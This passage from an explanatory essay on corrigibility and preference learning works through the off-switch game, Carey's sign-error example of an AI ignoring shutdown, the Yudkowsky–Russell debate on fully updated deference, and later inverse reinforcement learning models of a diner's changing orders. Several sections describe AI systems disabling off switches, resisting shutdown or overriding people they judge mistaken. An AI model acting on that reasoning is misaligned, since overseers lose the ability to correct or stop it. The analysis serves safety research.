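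In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI thinks that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1. The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person says about θ can change its decision. If she tells it to shut down before the damage occurs, it ignores her. The AI is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9, so the AI does more harm than good on average, however she instructs it.

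The faulty AI is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it assigns zero probability to its reward functions having the wrong sign. In the two-outcome example, this corresponds to p = 1.

A hard-coded shutdown command would help, because she could order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeyed. This would earn 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. But the sign error gives the AI a reason to avoid the situation in which the button works, if it can. Carey considers two ways to remove this reason. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct AI shut itself down. A reward equal to whatever the AI would have earned by continuing makes it almost indifferent, and then a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's hardware, can be enough reason to avoid that situation.

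The trial period from Milli and colleagues also misses some of these errors. For example, the traveller might always order refundable tickets, while the robot doesn't distinguish them from non-refundable ones. The robot then predicts every order correctly, concludes that its model is sound, and buys non-refundable tickets from then on. Carey points out that shutting down could be the better action in such a case.

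Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach and proves guarantees for an adapted version of the game from Garber and colleagues. It uses lexicographic utilities, so a higher-priority goal always outweighs a lower one, and it penalises first moves that permanently remove later options. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this method doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about people's preferences. The guarantee depends instead on defining the safety goals correctly.

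### Learning without deferring

An AI can learn from a person's answer without deferring to her. Neth illustrates this with the version of Rob who is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Suppose her answer is wrong 2% of the time and she says no. Rob should now think there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want it. But a good booking gains nine times as much as a bad one loses, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but he books the hotel whatever she says.

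A sensible prior might justify that. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't need to specify people's preferences correctly, since the AI would check with them. Neth argues that once answers can mislead, whether the AI defers depends on its prior, which is probably as hard to get right as the preferences. Neth adds that even the value of listening depends on assumptions. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly, can have reason to refuse free information.

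Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U_a only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

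In the two-outcome example with p = 0.6 and e = 0.1, deferring is worth 0.5. Suppose the AI could instead disable its switch, study the person's messages for a week, and then judge the action with an error rate of 5%. By the same arithmetic, this is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. The AI would bypass her today, while it is still very unsure, because it expects to become a better judge of her interests than she is.

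The problem of fully updated deference is that an AI can be uncertain about what people want and still resist being shut down. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a debate about it between Yudkowsky, of MIRI, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. In its example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes for the off switch, and the AI learns that blue paperclips are wrong. If it guessed between the other two theories, it would be right half the time. It would do better to accept shutdown than to guess if people, left alone, would achieve more than half of what it could achieve with the right theory. But it would do better still to resist, find out which remaining theory is correct, and then act on it. The AI's remaining uncertainty doesn't protect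 people, who in fact want none of the three.

Russell replied that the example is circular. An AI could be sure that people want one of three absurd things only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Russell also argued that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action the AI could propose. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has a reason to let people veto it. And if the AI's final reward function were slightly wrong but people still got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the AI.

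Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but the AI still wouldn't let people correct a mistake in the rule.

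According to the post, Russell's argument depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. If it couldn't, the argument works, because a system that has learned a person's true reward does no harm by ignoring a mistaken instruction. But the earlier results on misspecification show that a learner with a wrong model of people can settle on a wrong θ even with unlimited data. Russell's 99.9% also refers to the value achieved, but a reward function that is nearly correct can lead to a very bad policy, as the agent stuck at its instrumental goal showed. The argument about proposing to observe has the same limits as the rest of the theory. If the stakes are equal either way, an AI that is 99% sure its observing is good will ask permission only from someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

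So fully updated deference is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty as a safeguard against bad value learning, but a weaker one to using uncertainty while the AI still has a lot to learn and no better source than the person.

### When she is wrong about what she wants

In the off-switch game, the human knows U_a by definition. If U_a is only her current judgement of the action, a robot that aims to satisfy that judgement has a reason to defer to her even when she misunderstands her own interests. If U_a is the action's value under θ*, e must include the chance that she misjudges her own reward. Such errors differ from carelessness in other respects, but for a single decision, deferring is still better only if e is below 1 − p.

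Higher stakes don't necessarily make a person's mistakes rarer. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a person is wrong about whether she wants something, and she makes no other mistakes. If the action is worth 10 or −10 to her, she is still wrong 15% of the time, and a robot that is 90% sure she wants the action (p = 0.9) will bypass her. It would have deferred to a noisily rational person, who hardly ever makes a mistake that large.

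Asking again doesn't help either, because someone who is mistaken about her own taste gives the same wrong answer every time. If the 15% came from independent slips instead, a robot could ask three times and follow the majority, which would be wrong only 6% of the time. That is low enough for a robot with p = 0.9 to defer.

Inferring what she wants can also lose its advantage over obeying her. Suppose the person who orders coffee on 80% of days actually prefers tea but wrongly believes she prefers coffee. The robot that learns from her orders brings coffee almost every day. An obedient robot would bring tea on the days she ordered it by mistake, which might also let her discover that she likes it. The test for missing features wouldn't reveal the problem, because a preference for coffee explains her orders well.

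If a designer lets a robot allow for a person being wrong about what is good for her, the robot can also discount her objections. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to an action being good for her and assumes that she misjudges such actions 20% of the time. If she refuses, the probability falls only to 69%, so the robot still has a reason to go ahead if a good action would help her as much as a bad one would harm her. With an assumed error rate of 5%, her refusal would lower the probability to 32% and the robot would stop. The decision therefore depends on the robot's estimate of how often she is wrong, which it can't get from her refusals alone.

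If she learns by experience, the robot may also have a reason to override her that doesn't exist in the one-shot game. Suppose an action is available every day for T days and is worth 1 or −1 to her each time. She is wrong about it with probability e until she has tried it once, and after that she always decides correctly. If the robot defers throughout and she wrongly refuses, she never finds out. If it forces one trial and defers from then on, she loses 1 at most. Forcing the trial is better on average when

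T × p × e > (1 − p)(1 − e)

With p = 0.6 and a single day, this requires an error rate above 40%, as before. With ten days, a rate above about 6% is enough. The robot in the assistive bandit relied on the same advantage when it gave people options they hadn't asked for.

This calculation ignores any objection she has to being forced, which a fuller reward function would include. It also assumes that the trial reveals her reward function without changing it, which would be false if the action were an injection of heroin.

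## What the same behaviour reveals under each assumption

Whether an AI should overrule someone to have her try something once depends on whether she already knows what she likes. The AI has to judge that from her behaviour, which can support several answers. For example, a diner eats at the same restaurant ten times, ordering dish A at the first five meals and dish B at the next five. An AI system that knows what she ordered, but not how much she enjoyed it, has to choose her eleventh meal.

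### Ten meals and five interpretations

In the classical model, her reward parameter θ is fixed, she knows it, and she is noisily rational. She therefore orders B with the same probability p at every meal, so this sequence has probability p⁵(1 − p)⁵. That is highest at p = ½, where it equals 1/1024, or about 0.001. The AI concludes that she likes the dishes equally, or that she orders at random, and expects either dish next time with equal probability. It would conclude the same if she had alternated between the dishes, because the order of her choices doesn't affect the probability.

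Now suppose that her favourite dish changes once, from A to B, and that she orders her current favourite 90% of the time. The change could come at any of the nine points between meals, with equal probability. If it came after the fifth meal, all ten orders match her favourite, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. If it came one meal earlier or later, one order was a slip, and the probability falls to 0.039. With k as the number of meals before the change, the average over all nine points is

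(1/9) × Σ_k 0.9^(10 − |k − 5|) × 0.1^|k − 5| ≈ 0.048

This is about fifty times the probability under indifference. If the AI had initially assigned a 5% probability to a change of this kind and 95% to indifference, the ten orders would raise the probability of a change to 72%.

The factor of fifty depends on how reliably she orders her favourite. If she orders it 70% of the time, the factor drops to about eight, and at 60% it drops to about three. It also halves if the model allows for a change in either direction. But the switch is still better evidence of a new favourite than of indifference.

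Two kinds of model can explain why a person switches from choosing A to choosing B. In a learning model, she liked B better all along and found out by trying it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* implies that an observer who assumes only that her average regret approaches zero can infer that B is best for her, but not by how much. In a model of changing taste, she liked A better at first and likes B better now.

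In a CIRL model, the diner knows θ and knows that the AI will order for her later, so she may instead have ordered both dishes to show that she values both, like the human who made one paperclip and one staple. If all 252 ways to order each dish five times would serve equally well as the signal, this sequence has probability 1/252, or about 0.004. That is four times as likely as under indifference, but only a twelfth as likely as under a single change of favourite. If she and the AI had agreed that five of one dish followed by five of the other means "I like both", the sequence would be almost certain. The AI's conclusion therefore depends on a convention that it can't infer from the orders alone.

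Finally, the AI may have influenced her. Suppose it recommended A for five meals and then B for five, and she follows its advice 90% of the time regardless of her own taste. The sequence then has probability 0.349 and carries no information about her taste. The probability is this high partly because the record of advice fixes when she should switch. Chaney (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, describes the error of modelling users' behaviour without accounting for the recommendations they saw. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to correct for this by estimating, from a single snapshot of users' ratings, which items people rated because a system had recommended them.

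Orders that go against the advice are much more informative. If the AI had recommended B from the start, an indifferent diner who follows advice 90% of the time would order A at each of the first five meals once in 100,000 cases.

An AI can also give too little weight to orders that followed its advice. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) uses a causal diagram in which recommendations and the user's true preferences both affect her ratings, but her preferences stay the same, so the diagram can't represent advice that changes what she likes. The AI also shouldn't ignore the last four orders if its advice only got her to try B and she kept ordering it because she enjoyed it.

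### Why learning and change fit equally well

The learning model and the changing-taste model both give the sequence a probability of 0.048, because her orders depend only on which dish she favours at the time. That favourite comes from her estimate, θ̂_t, in the learning model and from θ_t itself in the changing-taste model. Both models also predict that she will probably order B next, so watching further meals won't help tell them apart. As with the woman who gave up pottery, the models differ only on whether the earlier choices were a mistake.

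In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, the economists de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) study how much behaviour can be explained by learning when an analyst knows a person's payoffs but not what information that person receives. In one example, a chief executive pays 1 for the first round of a project and then pulls out. She loses 1 whether the project is good or bad, so never investing would have been better either way. Her choices could still make sense if she received good news before the first round and bad news after it.

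They prove that learning fails to explain a sequence of choices only if a single rule for deviating from it would have left the person better off whatever information she had. The rule can depend only on what she has done so far. For example, a firm can bet on one of two technologies now or bet later, which multiplies its payoff by δ. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one 3. Choosing by coin toss now pays 4 on average and waiting pays at most 5δ, so learning can explain waiting only if 5δ is at least 4.

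Learning can explain any sequence of As and Bs the diner orders, because new information about the dishes could arrive between any two meals. The diner's orders therefore always pass this test, and the model's fit to one person is weak evidence that the person is learning.

Groups are easier to test. In the investment example, a firm that completes a good project earns 2 and one that pulls out loses 1. Firms wouldn't start if they expected a loss, so no more than two thirds of those that start can pull out. If 80% of a large sample did, the analyst would have to reject the assumption that the firms were learning rationally with these payoffs.

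People have long asked whether learning explains every change in preference. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines the economist Gary Becker's view that fixed tastes can explain behaviour generally. In the most restrictive of its three models, every change comes from new information. *A model of non-informational preference change* allows for other causes. It describes each option along many dimensions, only some of which matter to the person. Her preferences can change when different dimensions start to matter. The diner may always have known that A contains meat and only recently begun to care.

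Her orders at other restaurants may help distinguish these explanations. If she now wants to avoid meat, she will probably avoid it there too, but if she just discovered that this kitchen makes a good dish B, her orders elsewhere needn't change.

### What could tell them apart

The AI could ask her, but what it learns depends on the question. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose among lotteries over five rounds. The researchers later asked whether they preferred their first or last choice, without saying which was which. About 71% named the last and 25.5% the first. The paper takes this as a sign that people had learned their preferences. But someone whose taste had changed would also name her last choice, so the answer shows only that the later choice wasn't a slip.

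A better question for the diner is how much she enjoyed A at the time. If she says she never liked it much and wishes she had tried B sooner, that supports the learning explanation, because someone whose taste changed has no reason to regret the early meals. But the diner may misremember those meals, so a rating after each one would be more reliable.

In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of this kind from participants who chose repeatedly between styles of music and reported their satisfaction after each choice. In the best-fitting model, people learn their taste by listening, explore less over time, and grow tired of what they have just heard. Participants passed over the style they could expect to enjoy most in 61.5% of choices when the styles were unfamiliar and in 44.7% when they were familiar. An AI that assumes people choose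 their favourite 90% of the time would misinterpret much of this exploration.

Boredom could also explain the diner's switch. She may always have liked A a little better but needed a break from it. Offering A again after a few weeks would test this, because a bored diner would go back to it, while one who had learned that B was better, or whose taste had changed for good, probably wouldn't.

An experiment with many diners could distinguish learning from a change in taste. The restaurant could give a free portion of B to half of its new customers at their first meal and to the rest at their sixth. If people switch soon after the free portion, whenever it comes, they are probably learning. If both groups switch around the sixth meal, something else, such as the weather, is changing their taste.

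Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki prove a related result for groups in *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019). Suppose many people choose dish A over dish B, and later choose between the same two dishes again. If their tastes are fixed and they are only learning about them, some of them must choose A again, because by conservation of expected evidence, someone who expects A to be better can't also be certain that she will come to think B is better. So if they all switched to B, learning couldn't explain the switch.

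The test works only if the later choice is between two dishes. With three, someone might choose a safe dish because she doesn't know whether she loves or hates each of the other two, then drop it for good once she finds out. The theorem also assumes that past choices don't affect what people learn or like, so it doesn't cover a diner who learns by eating. Frick and colleagues outline an extension for such cases.

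### What a change of behaviour can add

Someone who is still learning what her options lead to can reveal more about her preferences than someone who already knows. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of a person with two options, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. Now suppose the fruit is random instead, whichever option she picks. If she knows this, she picks at random, and her choices don't show which fruit she likes. If she doesn't know it, she will tend to repeat an option that gave her the fruit she likes and avoid one that didn't. An observer who sees which fruit she got can then infer which one she likes from whether she switches options.

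Similarly, if a waiter had accidentally brought the diner B at the fifth meal, her switch to B at the sixth would be good evidence that she had enjoyed it.

The observer needs to know whether the person is learning. In a simulation on a small grid, Giles and Chan gave the observer 25 possible reward functions, each starting at a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who wrongly treated a learner as already knowing what to do gave the correct reward function a probability barely above 4%. An observer who made the opposite mistake did about as badly. Being wrong about the details of how the person learned did much less harm. In one case, the observer still gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20% over most of the range of settings.

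Learners aren't always more informative. When the simulated people made few random errors, those who had nothing left to learn revealed more.

### Actions meant as signals

The instructive demonstrators in the CIRL experiment taught a robot that assumed they were ordinary experts. A robot can learn more if it takes into account that the person is teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a person pedagogic if she considers what the robot will infer from her actions, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions with that in mind. People do something similar in conversation. If someone says that some of the guests have arrived, we infer that others haven't, because the speaker would otherwise have said that everyone had.

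In one example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach, so when she waits at a point where someone making salad would add it, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A robot using standard IRL doesn't. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the person and robot made the right meal 97% of the time when the robot was pragmatic and 46% when it used standard IRL. At β = 1, the figures were only 29% and 24%, because the person's actions were too noisy to work as signals.

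The inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fisac identified shows why ordinary IRL can't always catch up. In their block-building example, a block beside the stack suits both shapes and a block on top suits only the second, so a block beside the stack can raise the robot's belief in the first shape only from b to 2b/(1 + b). In general, if k actions are best for her real goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are best for the only other goal, the limit is

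m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

If both goals have the same best actions, her choice can't change the robot's belief at all.

A robot can get past this limit by reasoning in four steps:

1. A person who ignores the robot chooses a block that suits her shape.
2. A naive robot assumes that she is this kind of person and usually makes the best reply, with some random errors.
3. A person who understands the naive robot chooses the block that will get the most useful reply from it.
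4. The pragmatic robot assumes that she is the person in step 3.

Suppose b is 0.2 and the naive robot has a β of 1. If the person places a block beside the stack, the robot completes the first shape 34% of the time and the second 66%. If the person places it on top, the first shape is impossible, and the robot completes the second 88% of the time. A person who wants the second shape should therefore start on top, and one who wants the first should start beside the stack, so the pragmatic robot can be certain that a block beside the stack means the person wants the first shape. A robot using ordinary IRL would raise its probability for the first shape only to one third and would build the wrong shape.

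The naive robot's random errors are essential. If it never made any, it would complete the second shape after either block, and neither person would have a reason to prefer one block to the other. The person also has to be very reliable. With the same numbers, a block beside the stack raises the pragmatic robot's belief to only 31% if her own β is 1, but to 95% if it is 10.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for highly rational players, this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. The pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The second condition fails when a diner who prefers A orders B to send a message, because she has to eat a worse meal. Lazarski and Fisac also leave open what happens when one action is the best signal for several goals.

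A person and a robot can also use different conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red button and a blue button that stand for a red object and a blue object. The obvious convention is to match the colours, but the opposite convention would work equally well if both the person and the robot used it.

### When the person isn't teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens if a robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. In their example, a person walks to a goal while a robot tries to learn whether walking on grass is allowed. If it isn't, the person has to take the pavement. If it is, a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass.

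Suppose the robot starts out undecided (b = ½) and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that she isn't teaching, becomes two thirds sure that grass is forbidden (2b/(1 + b)). A pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching, becomes certain. If she just happened to take the pavement, that certainty is unjustified.

Milli and Dragan prove that a mismatch is worse in one direction. In any game where the person and the robot have the same payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

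- a pedagogic robot with a person who is teaching;
- a literal robot with a person who is teaching;
- a literal robot with a person who isn't;
- a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't.

The proof compares each person-robot pairing with the next one in the ranking. The first is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because, by definition, teaching a literal robot doesn't lower the payoff. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching.

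A mismatch can cause many mistakes in the block example. Suppose b is 0.2 and matches how often people want the first shape. An ordinary IRL robot always completes the second shape, so it is wrong 20% of the time. If nobody is teaching, half of the people who want the second shape start beside the stack. The pragmatic robot builds the first shape for all of them, so it is wrong 40% of the time. It makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary robot only if more than half of the people are teaching.

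Milli and Dragan tested this with recorded behaviour from 60 people who moved around a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them points. Some people only collected points for themselves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they often visited several safe colours or walked in loops to show which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

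One reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching were better described by the model of a teacher. In simulation, though, this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to about 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. So Milli and Dragan infer that real teachers also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help, and it can provably make matters worse. Some actions already identify a person's goal, so predicting how often she takes them adds nothing to what the robot can infer. A model can therefore predict behaviour better overall by predicting those actions very well, yet be worse at interpreting the ambiguous ones.

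Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control. Someone who wants the first shape and knows how the robot interprets blocks can always get it, while below b = ⅓ she can't get it from the ordinary robot. This is a good argument for users who know how the robot works, but Milli and Dragan's results favour the literal robot for new users. If a diner tries B out of curiosity, a robot that mistakes her order for a deliberate message may serve her B for weeks.

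### Things that she didn't notice

Perhaps B was on the back of the menu and she first saw it at the sixth meal. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use people's actions to estimate what they overlook. They assume a person plans with a simplified picture of her surroundings that leaves some objects out. She is more likely to use a picture that leads to good plans and contains few objects, but habit also affects what she includes. For example, a driver from a warm region may habitually ignore ice. The method looks for the habits that make the person's recorded actions most likely.

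In a simple driving game, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits. The method recovered some habits well, such as ignoring traffic cones, but was less accurate for habits involving parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits, so those habits have little effect on how they drive.

Another test used IRL to explain the behaviour of a driver who ignored ice, assuming that she saw everything and might enjoy driving on it. Even after adjustments to the reward for ice, the amount of noise and the discount factor, the IRL model didn't reproduce her behaviour. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the model mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach its goal.

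In more realistic simulations based on recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate a driver's habits. But all the drivers were simulated, and the method assumes the reward is known. It could estimate whether the diner overlooks the back of the menu only if the AI already knew which dish she would like. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and attention together to future work.

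### Corrections and questions

People also reveal their preferences by correcting an AI or asking it something. Suppose the AI orders B for the diner's eleventh meal, and she sends it back and asks for A. In the classical model, this counts as one more order of A, for a total of six orders of A and five of B. In a model where her taste can change, the correction can shift the AI's estimate much more. If the AI thought there was a 10% chance that her favourite had changed back to A, and she still asks for her favourite 90% of the time, the correction raises that chance to 50%.

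If she instead asks what is in dish B, a learning model can treat the question as a sign that she is unsure of her own reward function, and should then give less weight to her earlier orders. A CIRL model can't interpret the question this way because it assumes she knows her reward function. The AI's answer may also affect what she orders next.

| Model | She keeps ordering B | She switches from A to B | She sends B back and asks for A | She asks what is in B | What the model must assume |
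|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known taste | She prefers B, and how often she orders it shows by how much | With five orders of each, she likes both equally | One more order of A | Nothing about her taste | She knows her taste, it never changes, and her slips are random |
| Learning | She has probably settled on B, but may know little about other dishes | She found B better | She now thinks A is better, or is trying it again | She is unsure about B | Her true taste is fixed, and the AI knows roughly how she learns |
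| Changing taste | She likes B now | She liked A then and likes B now | Her taste may have changed back | Her taste may be starting to change | How often tastes change, and which version of her counts |
| CIRL with deliberate signals | She wants the AI to serve B | She may value both | A clear message that B is wrong | The ingredients matter to her | She knows her taste, is teaching, and uses the same code as the AI |
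| Influence of the AI's advice | Little if the AI recommended B, a lot if it didn't | Little if the advice changed at the same time | Strong evidence for A, because she rejected the AI's choice | The AI's answer may affect her next order | A record of the advice and a good estimate of its effect |
| Limited attention | She may not have noticed the other dishes | She may have just noticed B | She may have just remembered A | She has noticed B | What she might overlook, and her reward function from another source |
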